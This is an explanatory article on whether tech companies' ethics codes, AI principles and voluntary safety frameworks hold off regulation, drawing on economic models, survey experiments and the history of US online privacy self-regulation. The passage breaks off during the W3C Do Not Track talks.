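# Corporate ethics codes and the avoidance of regulation in the technology industry

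## The claim that ethics codes hold off regulation

Technology companies publish principles, charters, safety policies and pledges made at government summits that set out values and limits for their own conduct. The law seldom requires these documents, and a company can usually rewrite its own. Since about 2018, some lawyers, philosophers and social scientists have argued that such documents help companies avoid regulation. They say a public promise to behave well makes a law on the same subject seem less urgent, leaving citizens with a promise they cannot enforce. Others reply that codes address conduct that no law yet covers and give legislators something to work from. Most of the recent argument concerns artificial intelligence (AI).

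An ethics code is any text in which a company states limits or values for its own conduct without being legally required to, such as the AI principles Google issued in 2018. Self-regulation is the wider practice in which a company or industry writes, applies and changes its own rules. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) describes how Microsoft wrote a set of AI principles, invested in the Israeli facial recognition company AnyVision, and then itself declared that AnyVision complied with them, although former AnyVision employees said otherwise. A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority or court can enforce against a company. Every car on the road, for example, must have passed an official safety approval. Accountability means having to answer to someone outside the company who can inspect, judge and impose a consequence. Facebook was held accountable in 2017, when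 the European Commission fined it 110 million euros for misleading information about its takeover of WhatsApp, a case cited in *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Nemitz, 2018).

### How the codes multiplied

Green traces the rise of "tech ethics" to a run of scandals between 2016 and 2018. In 2016, ProPublica reported that an algorithm used in American criminal courts wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Fake news stories spread through Facebook during that year's presidential election. In 2018, the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling firm, had harvested data from as many as 87 million Facebook profiles without permission. It also learned that Google was developing software for the Pentagon to analyse drone footage, under the name Project Maven. Many people in the industry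 and in universities concluded that engineers lacked ethical training and companies lacked ethical principles, which made written principles the obvious remedy.

Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, recalls in a 2024 essay for Public Seminar that Google released its ethics code during a staff protest against Project Maven. The code ruled out developing weapons but not working for armed forces, and Google's chief executive would not say whether Maven counted as a component of a weapon.

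Several research teams have tried to count the AI ethics documents that followed. In a 2020 Berkman Klein Center interview, *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, Fjeld recalled that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of new AI principles "every other day". Her team's sample of 36 prominent documents includes 2 from its earliest year and 16 from 2018. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) identified 84 guidelines, 88% of them released after 2016. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) gathered 200, of which 129 dated from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018. The samples overlap and the teams used different inclusion criteria, so comparing the totals does not show how quickly the number of documents grew.

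The surveys also include codes from outside industry. Companies issued 19 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues found, and government agencies issued 18. In the larger collection, each group accounts for 24%. Corrêa and colleagues find this parity concerning. They write that the industry noticed the demand for regulation and quickly proposed rules for itself, though they allow that many of the promises may be genuine.

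Since about 2023, the leading AI companies have mostly called their promises voluntary commitments or safety frameworks rather than ethics codes. Several gave voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and more followed at a summit in Seoul. Individual developers also published safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced such a framework by November 2025, over half of them that year. The frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattack capabilities and autonomous behaviour by AI models.

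Frontier safety policies are more specific than a principle such as fairness. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) credits the AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky with the standard description of their structure, the "if-then commitment", under which a developer must have protections Y in place if a model has capability X. These policies still belong with the older codes in this dispute because developers write them and many of their measures are voluntary.

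### Where the charge comes from

The charge took shape in 2018, at the height of the boom. Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, heard the speaker Chris Marsden use the phrase "ethics-washing" at a conference in Cambridge that May and put it in the subtitle of his essay *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018). Ethics washing means using ethical language or ethics bodies to appear responsible, and to deflect criticism or law, without a matching change in conduct. The essay describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for the fact that the health data of 1.6 million people had been shared with DeepMind without a legal basis.

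Wagner criticized governments as much as companies. He argued that ethics gives officials who cannot or will not regulate an "easy" way to appear to act. His main example was the European Commission, which in 2018 planned to draft AI ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why the Commission did not simply call for those rights to be implemented in digital technologies. He called rights that had been turned into guidelines "potential fundamental rights", because a person whose rights a company ignored would have no legal recourse. The Commission had threatened stricter rules but had not specified when it would impose them, so companies would have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before anyone made them binding.

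The documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected give some support to Wagner's point about governments. About 98% contain guidance without legal force, and only 4.5% propose stricter regulation (a document could do both). Even among the documents that governments produced, only 18.7% propose binding rules. Much of this follows from how the team built its sample, which drew on two existing inventories of AI guidelines and principles that are unlikely to include many statutes.

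Nemitz, an official in the Commission's justice department, was blunter. He wrote that large technology companies had begun to finance AI ethics initiatives and were thereby "effectively delaying the debate and work on law for AI". He objects on constitutional grounds. Under a principle he calls essentiality, any matter that touches fundamental rights or is important to the state must go through a parliament. When a company settles such a matter in an ethics code, voters and their representatives have no part in it. He also points to the precedents of building codes, which architects must follow, and the legal duty to wear seat belts, which the car industry fought and which eventually halved traffic deaths. But when he makes the charge of delay, he names no bill that an ethics initiative slowed down.

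Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford who sat on the Commission's AI expert group, separated practices that the word "washing" tends to run together. Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, defines five:

- Ethics shopping: picking principles from the many on offer so as to justify what one already does.
- Ethics bluewashing: making misleading claims or taking superficial measures in order to look more ethical than one is, by analogy with greenwashing.
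- Ethics lobbying: exploiting ethics to "delay, revise, replace, or avoid good and necessary legislation" or its enforcement.
- Ethics dumping: doing research abroad that would be unacceptable at home, and importing the results.
- Ethics shirking: doing less and less ethical work in places where it seems to bring a lower return.

Only ethics lobbying directly concerns the avoidance of law. A company could bluewash its products when no legislation is pending, and another could follow its code faithfully and still cite it to legislators as a reason not to act. Floridi's definition covers only law that is "good and necessary". A company that used its code to stop a foolish law would not be engaged in ethics lobbying, so anyone who applies the term has to decide first whether the law deserved to pass.

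Other critics soon published insider accounts, including Rodrigo Ochigame on ethics research at the MIT Media Lab and Thomas Metzinger on the European Commission's expert group. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) used the term "ethics bashing" for the opposite error of dismissing ethics itself because companies misuse it.

### Four claims that evidence could settle

Critics often state the charge as one accusation. It contains four claims, and evidence for one of them does little to support the rest:

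1. Companies publish codes when a law threatens.
2. A published code lowers the demand for a law.
3. The code constrains the company little.
4. The company opposes binding versions of the promises in its own code.

Timing is the easiest of these kinds of evidence to check, but it is also the weakest. The surge in ethics documents in 2018 coincided with the controversies over Cambridge Analytica and Project Maven, but a scandal can prompt codes, bills and newspaper investigations at the same time. Stronger evidence would link publication to a specific legislative threat and show that companies lost interest in their codes once the threat had passed.

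The argument depends mostly on the claim that codes reduce demand for a law. If legislators and voters wanted a law just as much after reading a code, even an empty code would not hinder legislation. People in the industry seem to believe that codes do reduce demand. Green quotes an ethnography of Silicon Valley by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, who found it routine at ethics events to hear ethics framed as self-regulation "necessary to stave off increased governmental regulation". This is good evidence that participants hope ethics codes will hold off regulation. It is harder to establish whether they do, because nobody can observe the law that would have passed without the code.

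The claim that codes constrain little fails to distinguish a company's conduct from its accountability. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares different ways of governing AI, rates the voluntary commitments of the leading AI developers as "failing" on accountability because the developers revise them unilaterally and have no common threshold for a dangerous capability. It also credits these companies with more safety infrastructure than any law required, including test protocols and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A company may thus take many safety measures without being accountable to anyone for them. Jobin and colleagues found a related pattern in how older guidelines discussed transparency. Proposals for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions,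 which need no outside inspector.

Nemitz cites press reports that Google and Facebook worked quietly against a privacy initiative in California in 2018 as evidence that companies oppose binding rules. He also notes that Microsoft had called for new AI laws in January of that year, but he does not count this as a refutation. General statements in favour of regulation reveal little, because a dominant company is well placed to influence what a law contains, and the law binds its smaller competitors too. A company's response to a bill that would oblige it to do what it has already promised is better evidence. If the company means to keep the promise anyway, such a bill takes away its freedom to change its mind and adds the expense of proving compliance and the risk of penalties. A badly drafted bill can make that expense and risk large, so opposition to a single bill is not conclusive evidence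 either.

None of the four claims requires bad faith, though the term "ethics washing" often implies it. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, defines the term as "feigning ethical consideration", which outsiders can seldom prove. Codes may cluster around legislative threats because, as Floridi observes, organisations fear appearing to be left behind when others publish theirs. A code lowers the demand for law by reassuring legislators, and a sincere code may well reassure them more than a cynical one. Competition can weaken even a sincere commitment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds that when one developer lowers its standards, the others face market incentives to follow. A company's lobbyists can also fight a bill over its cost while the colleagues who drafted the company's code sincerely believe in it. Nemitz himself grants that many people who work for these companies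 have the best intentions.

### The case for codes

Floridi supplied much of the critics' vocabulary, but he also argues that self-regulation can complement the law, though not replace it. Legislation may not exist yet, as with experiments in augmented reality, or it may need ethical interpretation, as with the right to an explanation under the EU's data protection regulation. Sometimes it is better not to do something the law permits, such as automating a medical procedure with no human supervision, or to do something the law does not require, such as improving working conditions in the gig economy. Nemitz partly agrees. He welcomes ethics inside companies where it goes beyond legal requirements, but objects when it replaces them. Wagner would accept an ethical framework as serious if it met six conditions, including independent outside oversight, no substitution of ethics for rights, and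 a clear statement of what happens when the company's commitments conflict with the law.

A bolder defence is that codes bring law closer. Karnofsky argued that if-then commitments let companies prepare for catastrophic risks without first agreeing on whether those risks are imminent, and that voluntary adoption could serve as a prototype for later regulation. Legislators would then have rules that companies had already tried. Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena took a similar view of existing guidelines in a 2020 report for the Council of Europe, which reviewed them as material for mandatory rules. They warned that the guidelines gave little coverage to sustainability, dignity and solidarity, that nearly half did not explicitly call for the promotion of human rights, and that a legislature that copied them could copy these gaps too. A company whose code becomes the template for a law has also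 had a large say in that law, which brings the prototype defence uncomfortably close to the revising of legislation that Floridi includes in his definition of ethics lobbying.

Events in the European Union, Wagner's main example, have since favored the defenders more than his essay would suggest. The expert group published its guidelines in April 2019, and by 2024, as Asaro notes in Public Seminar, the EU was putting a dedicated legal framework for AI into effect. The guidelines did not prevent a law there, although they came from a body appointed by the Commission and not from a company. The sequence alone cannot show whether the guidelines shortened or lengthened the five years between the two.

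## How a voluntary promise can prevent a law

Economists had explained how a company's promise could hold off a law well before the debate over AI principles began. They were mostly studying polluting industries, and they started from the observation that laws take effort to obtain. Somebody has to notice a problem, recruit supporters, pay for research and press legislators for months or years, with no certainty of success. People will do this only if the law would improve matters enough to justify the effort. A company that voluntarily makes a small improvement leaves less for a stricter law to achieve, which makes that law less likely. This is called preemption by self-regulation.

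### The cheapest promise that works

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, analysed political campaigns the way economists analyse a new competitor entering a market. An established firm can try to deter a competitor, for instance by building so much capacity that prices would collapse if anyone else started producing. In politics, the entrant is the public, which enters by organising for a law. The firm again spends money to keep the entrant out, but it does this by making the public better off. A factory that voluntarily cuts its emissions leaves its neighbours with less to gain from an emissions law. If the remaining gain is too small to justify the effort and expense of organising, they don't campaign for the law.

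Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would be worth 120 to the public and would cost the industry 100. A campaign for the law costs the public 50 and succeeds with probability 0.6. Without a code, the expected benefit of campaigning is 0.6 × 120 = 72, which leaves the public a net gain of 22 after the cost of the campaign. People therefore campaign, and the industry faces an expected loss of 0.6 × 100 = 60.

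Now suppose the industry adopts a code that costs it 20 and is worth 40 to the public. A law would then add only 80 to the public's benefit, so the expected gain from campaigning falls to 0.6 × (120 − 40) = 48. A campaign costs 50, so nobody campaigns. The public gets 40 from the code, and the industry has spent 20 to avoid an expected loss of 60.

The public does better here with the code than by fighting, with 40 instead of 22, because it avoids the cost of a campaign. The same holds for other numbers. Let L be the value of the law, c the cost of a campaign, p its chance of success and v the value of the code. The code stops the campaign when p(L − v) is no greater than c, so v must be at least L − c/p, or about 36.7 in the example. Without a code, the public would expect pL − c, and the smallest code that stops the campaign is worth that amount divided by p. Since p cannot be more than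 1, a code that stops the campaign always gives people at least what they could have expected from the fight, provided they judge the code correctly.

The result changes when people misjudge the code. Suppose it is worth 5 but everyone believes it is worth 40. People decide whether to campaign based on what they believe, so they still don't campaign, and the public gets 5. They would have campaigned if they had known the code's true value.

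| Situation | Expected gain from campaigning, as people see it | Campaign? | What the public can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 72 | Yes | 22 |
| Code worth 40, and people know it | 48 | No | 40 |
| Code worth 5, but people believe 40 | 48 | No | 5 |
| Code worth 5, and people know it | 69 | Yes | 24 |

In this simple version, the harm comes from codes that look stronger than they are. Companies have a reason to write such codes, because an impressive document that changes little will usually cost less than a real restraint and will discourage campaigners just as well. Outsiders could help the public most by providing a reliable estimate of v, but companies that let nobody inspect their conduct withhold the information needed to make one.

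A code worth 40 when it is published can also be worth much less later. In the sums above, the code lasts as long as the law, but a company can usually drop a code more easily than a legislature can repeal a statute. Suppose the industry withdraws its code after the organisers have dispersed and the newspapers have lost interest, so that a new campaign would cost 80 instead of 50. The expected gain of 72 would no longer cover the cost, and the public would end up with neither a code nor a law. Some of the American online privacy codes of the late 1990s may fit this pattern.

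The industry can also lower the campaign's chance of success by lobbying against the bill. If lobbyists reduce that chance from 0.6 to 0.5, the smallest code that stops the campaign falls from about 36.7 to 20. Lobbying therefore lets a company stop the campaign with a weaker code. In this model, publishing principles and lobbying against a bill on the same subject complement each other, though a company that does both may look confused or hypocritical.

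The argument also implies that an industry facing a disorganised public has no reason to offer anything. In the example, once a campaign costs more than 72, people would not campaign even without a code. We would therefore expect companies to restrain themselves most where the public is best organised. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence of this in data on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases as membership rose.

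That finding supports the first of the critics' claims, that companies act when a law threatens, but it doesn't fit the charge of ethics washing well. Outsiders can measure a fall in toxic releases, whereas a company can publish a page of principles without changing its conduct. The measure of threat, membership in conservation groups, is also ambiguous. Members may lobby for laws, but they may also shun a polluter's products or refuse to work for it, so a firm that cleans up could be trying to please its customers.

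### Boycotts, regulators and delay

Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model pressure from activists and regulators as a single dynamic game, in which the players act over time and can choose to wait. Activists can boycott a firm, a regulator can impose a rule, and the firm can restrain itself in the hope of avoiding either.

Whether activists or firms benefit from being able to settle a dispute privately, through a firm's voluntary restraint, depends on whether a regulator is active. Without an active regulator, the firm restrains itself to prevent or end a boycott, and the private option helps activists and hurts firms. When a regulator is active, the firm restrains itself to prevent a public rule, and the option helps firms and hurts activists. The same code could therefore be a concession forced from a company or a way to avoid regulation, depending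 on what would have happened without it. Google's 2018 principles, which came out during the Project Maven protest, look more like a concession. A code that a company issues while a parliament is debating a bill looks more like an attempt to avoid regulation.

Egorov and Harstad also found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. This may be because a regulator who thinks a firm may soon act by itself has a reason to hold off and save the expense of writing and policing a rule. The firm then has little reason to hurry while the regulator waits. The European Commission put itself in a similar position in 2018 with its open-ended threat of stricter AI rules.

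The worked example leaves out the harm from delay because nothing in it takes time. If the law in that example were worth 12 a year for ten years, a two-year wait would lose the public 24, more than the 22 it could expect from campaigning. Even an honest code may do harm if legislators spend years waiting to see how well it works.

### How voters, activists and officials respond

All of this depends on people wanting a law less once companies have promised something. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether they do among voters, activists and government officials, the three groups that usually press for environmental rules. Their experiment used five American samples totaling 7,335 people.

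| Sample | When | People who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Members, donors and email subscribers of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group | October to December 2013 | 2,374 |
| People who had signed an online climate petition | February 2014 | 1,722 |
| US adults | April 2014 | 1,708 |
| Government officials, first sample | August to October 2015 | 923 |
| Government officials, second sample | October 2016 | 608 |

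Each person first read a short case for and against a strict measure and said whether the government should adopt it. One measure was a ban on plastic containers for prepackaged food and drink, which supporters said would protect the environment and opponents said would raise food prices. The others were bans on bluefin tuna sales, genetically modified foods, neonicotinoid insecticides, and wind turbines where birds might be at risk, and a requirement that every new car get at least 60 miles per gallon.

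The respondent then read about a voluntary programme and answered again. Malhotra and colleagues varied whether every company in the industry took part (a broad programme) or only half did (a narrow one). They also varied how much the programme required of those companies. For plastic packaging, a deep programme required 70% recycled content and a shallow one 30%. The respondent then answered a third time, about a programme with the same depth but the other breadth. The team converted the answers from a seven-point scale to a score from 0 to 100.

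Broad programmes had large effects on activists. Malhotra and colleagues report in their supporting information that a broad and deep programme lowered the Audubon group's support for regulation by 20 or 21 points, depending on whether the issue was the first, second or third a person saw. A broad but shallow programme lowered it by 13 to 16 points, and a narrow programme by only 1 to 3, whether deep or shallow. Among the petition signers, broad programmes lowered support by 17 to 19 points when deep and 10 to 13 when shallow, while narrow ones hardly changed it. These activists had given money or signed petitions for environmental causes, so one might have expected them to be hard to placate. Voters and officials were also less supportive of strict regulation after reading about modest programmes.

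The team ran simulations based on the experiment to see how such shifts might affect politics. Malhotra (2019) summarises the results for Stanford's business school. With no voluntary programme, the side in favour of regulation won in 68% of cases. It won in 4% when the programme was broad and deep, and in 16% when it was broad but shallow. An industry could thus get most of the political benefit from a modest promise, provided that every company made it. Malhotra concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective" and that outside bodies may need to audit what companies do and tell the public.

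In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation only when nearly all companies in an industry took part. In the published article, they wrote more cautiously that the effects were strongest when all of them did. The supporting information is more consistent with the cautious version. Among Audubon respondents who had just read about an industry-wide programme, one that covered half the industry left support about where it had started. But those who read about the half-industry programme on their first issue, with nothing to compare it with, lowered their support by 8 points if it was deep and 6 if it was shallow. Under the same conditions, the industry-wide programmes lowered support by 19 and 17 points. Partial efforts may therefore earn a company some goodwill among people who have not heard a better offer, although the petition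 signers moved by only 3 points in the same comparison.

Broad participation matters to this strategy, but each company would prefer that others do the restraining, because it benefits if a proposed law fails whether or not it restrained itself. This may help explain the appeal of joint pledges, such as the White House and Seoul commitments, over principles that one company issues alone. It is hard to say whether voters would take the dozen or so AI developers with safety frameworks for the whole industry, but many probably would.

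The promises described as "shallow" differed considerably across the six cases. Large drinks companies were using about 10% recycled material at the time, so a promise of 30% was a real improvement. The team itself described a promise that every new car would reach 40 miles per gallon as similar to the existing federal standard. Insecticide makers who offered farmers free training went only slightly beyond what the regulator already required of their labels. The figures above pool all six issues, so they do not show whether people gave up on a strict law as readily for almost nothing as for something useful.

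The experiment has a more basic limit as evidence about ethics washing. Respondents had to suppose that the companies really did take the steps, so they never had to decide whether to believe them. In the terms of the worked example, they knew that the code worth 40 was worth 40, so it was sensible for them to want a ban less. But the content of the promise mattered worryingly little. For the Audubon group, making an industry-wide programme deep instead of shallow lowered support by a further 4 to 7 points, while extending a programme from half the industry to all of it lowered support by 11 to 18. People who judge a code mainly by the number of companies behind it will sometimes overrate it badly.

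The results for officials need separate caution because only 9% of those the team emailed in 2015, and 6% in 2016, completed the survey. About four in five respondents worked in local government, which seldom writes rules for national industries. Saying in a survey that one no longer favours a ban is also a much smaller step than dropping a bill.

### When a promise makes people want a law

By contrast, Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found across two studies that announced changes in corporate practice can increase public support for legislation, though the effect differed with people's political orientation. They had reasoned that such news might either lower support, because the private sector seems to be handling the problem, or raise it, by drawing attention to an issue that people had not thought needed a law. They suggest that legislators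 might use corporate endorsements when they explain an issue to the public.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers asked about different kinds of law. Malhotra and colleagues paired a modest promise by companies to recycle more plastic with a much more drastic measure, a possible government ban on plastic containers. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require a practice companies had adopted. In one of their examples, large food companies have already switched to cage-free eggs, so a law requiring everyone to do so looks affordable and not very radical. A voter can reasonably think that voluntary action makes a ban unnecessary and makes a law requiring the same practice easier to accept.

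In the worked example, the code only lowered the gain from a law. Suppose it also makes the law easier to pass, because companies can no longer say that compliance is impossible. With a code worth 40, a campaign is worthwhile once its chance of success rises above 50 ÷ 80 = 0.625, and the chance was already 0.6. A code that raised this chance by only three percentage points would prompt the campaign it was supposed to prevent. Announcing the code could also persuade people that the problem is worse than they had thought. If they came to value the law at 160 instead of 120, the expected gain from campaigning would return to 72.

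This gives defenders of AI codes some support for the idea that voluntary commitments can serve as prototypes for law, but it suggests that the idea works best when the law copies the commitment. A bill requiring AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks would resemble Dana and Nadler's case, and the frameworks might help it pass. A bill banning developers from training certain models would be closer to the bans that Malhotra and colleagues studied, and the frameworks might well lower public support for it.

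Dana and Nadler accept the implication of Maxwell and colleagues' model that self-regulation can leave society better off even when it prevents a law, because it may avoid some of the costs of making and enforcing rules. They add that the benefit may be smaller than a law would have brought, and that it depends on the initiative being genuine rather than greenwashing.

Applying either set of findings to AI takes some guesswork. A shopper can picture a bottle with 30% recycled plastic, but few voters could explain what it means to test a model against a capability threshold. Voters might therefore judge a promise even more by how many companies make it and how well known they are, which would make an empty code more effective. Or they might distrust the companies so much that a promise has no effect on them.

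### The case that laws can do too much

The worked example assumes a law that brings the public 120 and costs the industry 100. But some laws cost more than they bring, and a code that prevented one of those would be a net benefit. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) makes a formal case of this kind.

The model is a race between two AI developers. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. The first to finish wins a large prize, and they share it if they tie. A developer that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

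With the main values that Han and colleagues use, a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. Their formulas give two careful developers an average gain of 51 each per round. If the risk of disaster is 60%, two careless developers gain about 31 each, so both would be better off if both were careful. But a careless developer facing a careful one gains about 61 and leaves its rival with less than 1. Each developer therefore gains more by cutting corners, whatever the other does, and a rule against cutting corners would help them both.

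At a risk of 20%, however, two careless developers get about 62 each, more than the 51 they would get by being careful, because the extra speed outweighs the occasional disaster. Punishing carelessness then leaves both worse off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only when the risk is high, but the risk of a new technology is hard to know in advance. They cite David Collingridge's dilemma that nobody can predict a technology's effects until people use it widely, and by then it is difficult to control.

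Their solution is to let each developer choose, before the race, whether to offer to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect if both agree. Either the other developer or an outside institution such as the European Union can then penalize a developer that breaks its commitment by slowing it down. A developer that declines to commit can take risks openly without penalty. Han and colleagues then simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing best, to see which strategies spread.

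When the risk is low, the open risk-takers come to dominate, which is the better outcome in this model. When the risk is moderate, the most successful players are safe with anyone who commits, careless with anyone who refuses, and ready to punish cheats, so refusing to commit brings no advantage. When the risk is very high, most players choose safety without any commitment. A system that punished all carelessness did worse. It suppressed worthwhile risk-taking when punishment was effective and punishers gave up little to impose it, and it left too much carelessness at moderate risk when they had to give up a lot.

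With the speeds above, carelessness is better for the group in the model whenever the chance of disaster is below one in three. This threshold is surprisingly high because a disaster destroys only the careless developer's own winnings and harms no user or bystander. If each developer's disaster also did 100 units of harm to outsiders on the same scale, at a risk of 20% the average gain of 62 would fall to 42, and safety would be the better choice again. Much of the case for regulating AI concerns harm to people who have no stake in the race, so the model probably overstates how often a safety law would go too far.

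The commitments in the model also differ from most of the documents in this dispute because developers join voluntarily but face a substantial penalty if they break their promise. When punishing a violator slowed the punisher just as much, some players began to promise safety and then ignore it. Han and colleagues stress that participants need an effective way to punish violators. The strength of the penalty also matters when an institution imposes it. The larger penalty they tried cuts a careless developer's speed from 1.5 times the normal speed to 0.5, well below that of a careful rival. The smaller one only removes the careless developer's lead, and it did less to promote safety at moderate risk.

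Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could make such commitments binding. A court could then enforce them against any company that signed, which makes the arrangement closer to an optional law than to self-regulation. A developer that can rewrite its own safety framework would instead resemble a player in the model who promises safety, cuts corners and keeps its full speed. The paper therefore makes a good case against punishing every risk alike, but it gives little reason to rely on promises that a company can take back.

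Han and colleagues also consider how far their model applies to other races, including the race to develop a vaccine. A vaccine maker cannot profit until the authorities approve its product, so it has to show that it followed the safety procedures. The winner of an AI race can usually release its system and profit without such approval.

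## Online privacy codes that appeared and vanished, 1997 to 2007

In the late 1990s, American companies that collected personal data formed a series of organisations to write and apply privacy rules. By the end of 2002, several of these had closed or lost almost all their members. They provide a better test of whether companies publish codes when threatened with legislation than the AI principles of 2018 do, because the threat came mainly from one agency, at known dates, and then receded.

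The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, could act against a company that broke its own privacy promises. It had no effective power to write general privacy rules, so its main threat was to ask Congress for a law. *Many Failures*, a history by Robert Gellman and Pam Dixon (2011), traces how the industry responded. Gellman is a privacy consultant, and Dixon directs the World Privacy Forum, the non-profit research group that published the history.

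### Four programmes

Fourteen companies that sold information for identifying or finding people, including Equifax, Experian and LexisNexis, announced the Individual Reference Services Group at an FTC workshop in June 1997. Members promised to restrict their use of non-public information about individuals and to supply it only to look-up services that followed the same principles. Each member was supposed to undergo a yearly review and publish a summary. The FTC advised Congress to let the group show that its principles could work, although the principles gave people no way to see the public records that the companies held about them. Gellman and Dixon found signs that some members had carried out reviews, but they found no reports on the group's website.

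The group closed in September 2001. Its lawyer said the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law, had made the principles unnecessary. But the Act covered financial institutions, not look-up services, and it had become law almost two years earlier. Gellman and Dixon refer to contemporary reports that members no longer felt threatened and had lost interest in paying for the organisation.

Christine Varney, a former FTC commissioner, founded the Online Privacy Alliance in 1998, and more than 60 companies and trade associations soon joined. According to *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation*, by the legal scholar Ira Rubinstein, the FTC's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, told Congress that year that the industry's efforts were "inadequate and disappointing", and recommended a law unless they improved significantly by the end of the year. The alliance published about 530 words of guidelines for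 privacy policies and left enforcement to separate "seal" programmes, which let approved companies display a badge. Gellman and Dixon found little or no sign of activity by the alliance after 2001. In 2011 its website still listed a member company that no longer existed.

The Privacy Leadership Initiative began in June 2000, weeks after the FTC formally recommended a privacy law. Its members included IBM, Ford and Procter & Gamble. It promised research, model practices for businesses, and a $30 million to $40 million campaign to show people how to protect their privacy online. Gellman and Dixon mention no arrangements for policing members. The initiative handed over its work in mid-2002, and by 2008 its old web address led to unrelated content about whether microwave popcorn causes lung disease.

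The Network Advertising Initiative had the most detailed rules. Its members placed adverts across many websites and used cookies, small files stored in a person's browser, to track people between sites. They announced the initiative in November 1999 at a government workshop on this practice. Rubinstein counts eight founding companies, while Gellman and Dixon count twelve. Members promised to tell people about the tracking, let them opt out of tailored adverts, and ask permission before attaching names to data already collected anonymously.

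To opt out of tailored adverts from the initiative's members, a person had to accept another cookie. Anyone who later cleared their cookies, perhaps to protect their privacy, also deleted the opt-out. The initiative assigned enforcement to TRUSTe, a company that issued privacy seals and was a member of the initiative for a year. TRUSTe published less and less about complaints and stopped reporting on them separately in 2006. Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that anyone had carried out the audits that the principles required. By 2002 only two members remained. The initiative later attracted more by creating an associate membership that did not require full compliance.

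| Year | The FTC and Congress | Industry programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | The FTC advises Congress to give look-up services a chance to regulate themselves | Individual Reference Services Group starts |
| 1998 | The FTC's chairman threatens to seek a general privacy law; Congress passes one for children | Online Privacy Alliance starts |
| 1999 | The FTC says a general law is not yet appropriate, then examines online tracking | Network Advertising Initiative starts |
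| 2000 | The FTC recommends a general law | Privacy Leadership Initiative starts; the advertisers publish their principles |
| 2001 | A new FTC chairman sets the question of a general law aside | Individual Reference Services Group closes; the Online Privacy Alliance goes quiet |
| 2002 | The FTC concentrates on problems such as spam and identity theft | Privacy Leadership Initiative ends; the advertisers' group falls to two members |
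| 2007–2008 | The FTC returns to online tracking | Companies rejoin the advertisers' group, which drafts new principles |

These dates support the critics' claim about timing well. The advertisers' group is the best evidence because it grew when the FTC took an interest, shrank when that interest faded, and grew again when it returned. A single scandal could have produced the first burst of codes, but not the second. The collapse of internet companies after 2000 may account for some of the lost members, but it does not explain why several companies joined, or said they would, when the FTC scheduled a meeting on tracking in 2007.

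The Better Business Bureaus' privacy programme, BBBOnline, fits the pattern less well. It opened in 1998 with independent verification and a procedure for settling disputes, and it continued for several years after the FTC lost interest. It stopped taking applications in 2007, just as the FTC was paying attention again. Only 244 companies had earned its seal by 2000, and Gellman and Dixon suspect that its stricter rules discouraged others.

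### The Do Not Track talks

The FTC's renewed interest also led to a more ambitious attempt at voluntary rules. In October 2007, advocacy groups led by the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the FTC for a Do Not Track list, modelled on the national list of people who refuse telemarketing calls. Advertisers would register the web domains they used for tracking, and people could download the list to limit tracking from those domains. Little happened until July 2010, when the FTC's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, departed from his script at a Senate hearing and called for an industry-led programme.

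By then, developers were turning the list into a browser setting. When a person switches it on, the browser signals with each page request that they do not want to be tracked. The signal does not block tracking, so it works only if the companies that receive it agree on its meaning and honour it.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, formed a working group in 2011 to define the signal and the duties of a website that received it. Tene and Hughes (2014) studied the group's talks in *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, through interviews with people from industry, government and advocacy groups. The two ran the International Association of Privacy Professionals, whose members manage privacy for companies and other organisations.

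By March 2014 the group listed 99 participants from 42 organisations, along with seven invited experts. A large company paid more than $68,000 to take part and a large non-profit paid $7,900, while the invited experts paid nothing. After 105 teleconferences, the group still had not agreed on a definition of "tracking". Some objected to collecting data about people's browsing, but advertisers wanted to keep collecting it for several purposes. Participants at an early workshop had shown their preferences by humming, and nobody was sure how much agreement counted as consensus. The chairs could not impose a compromise.

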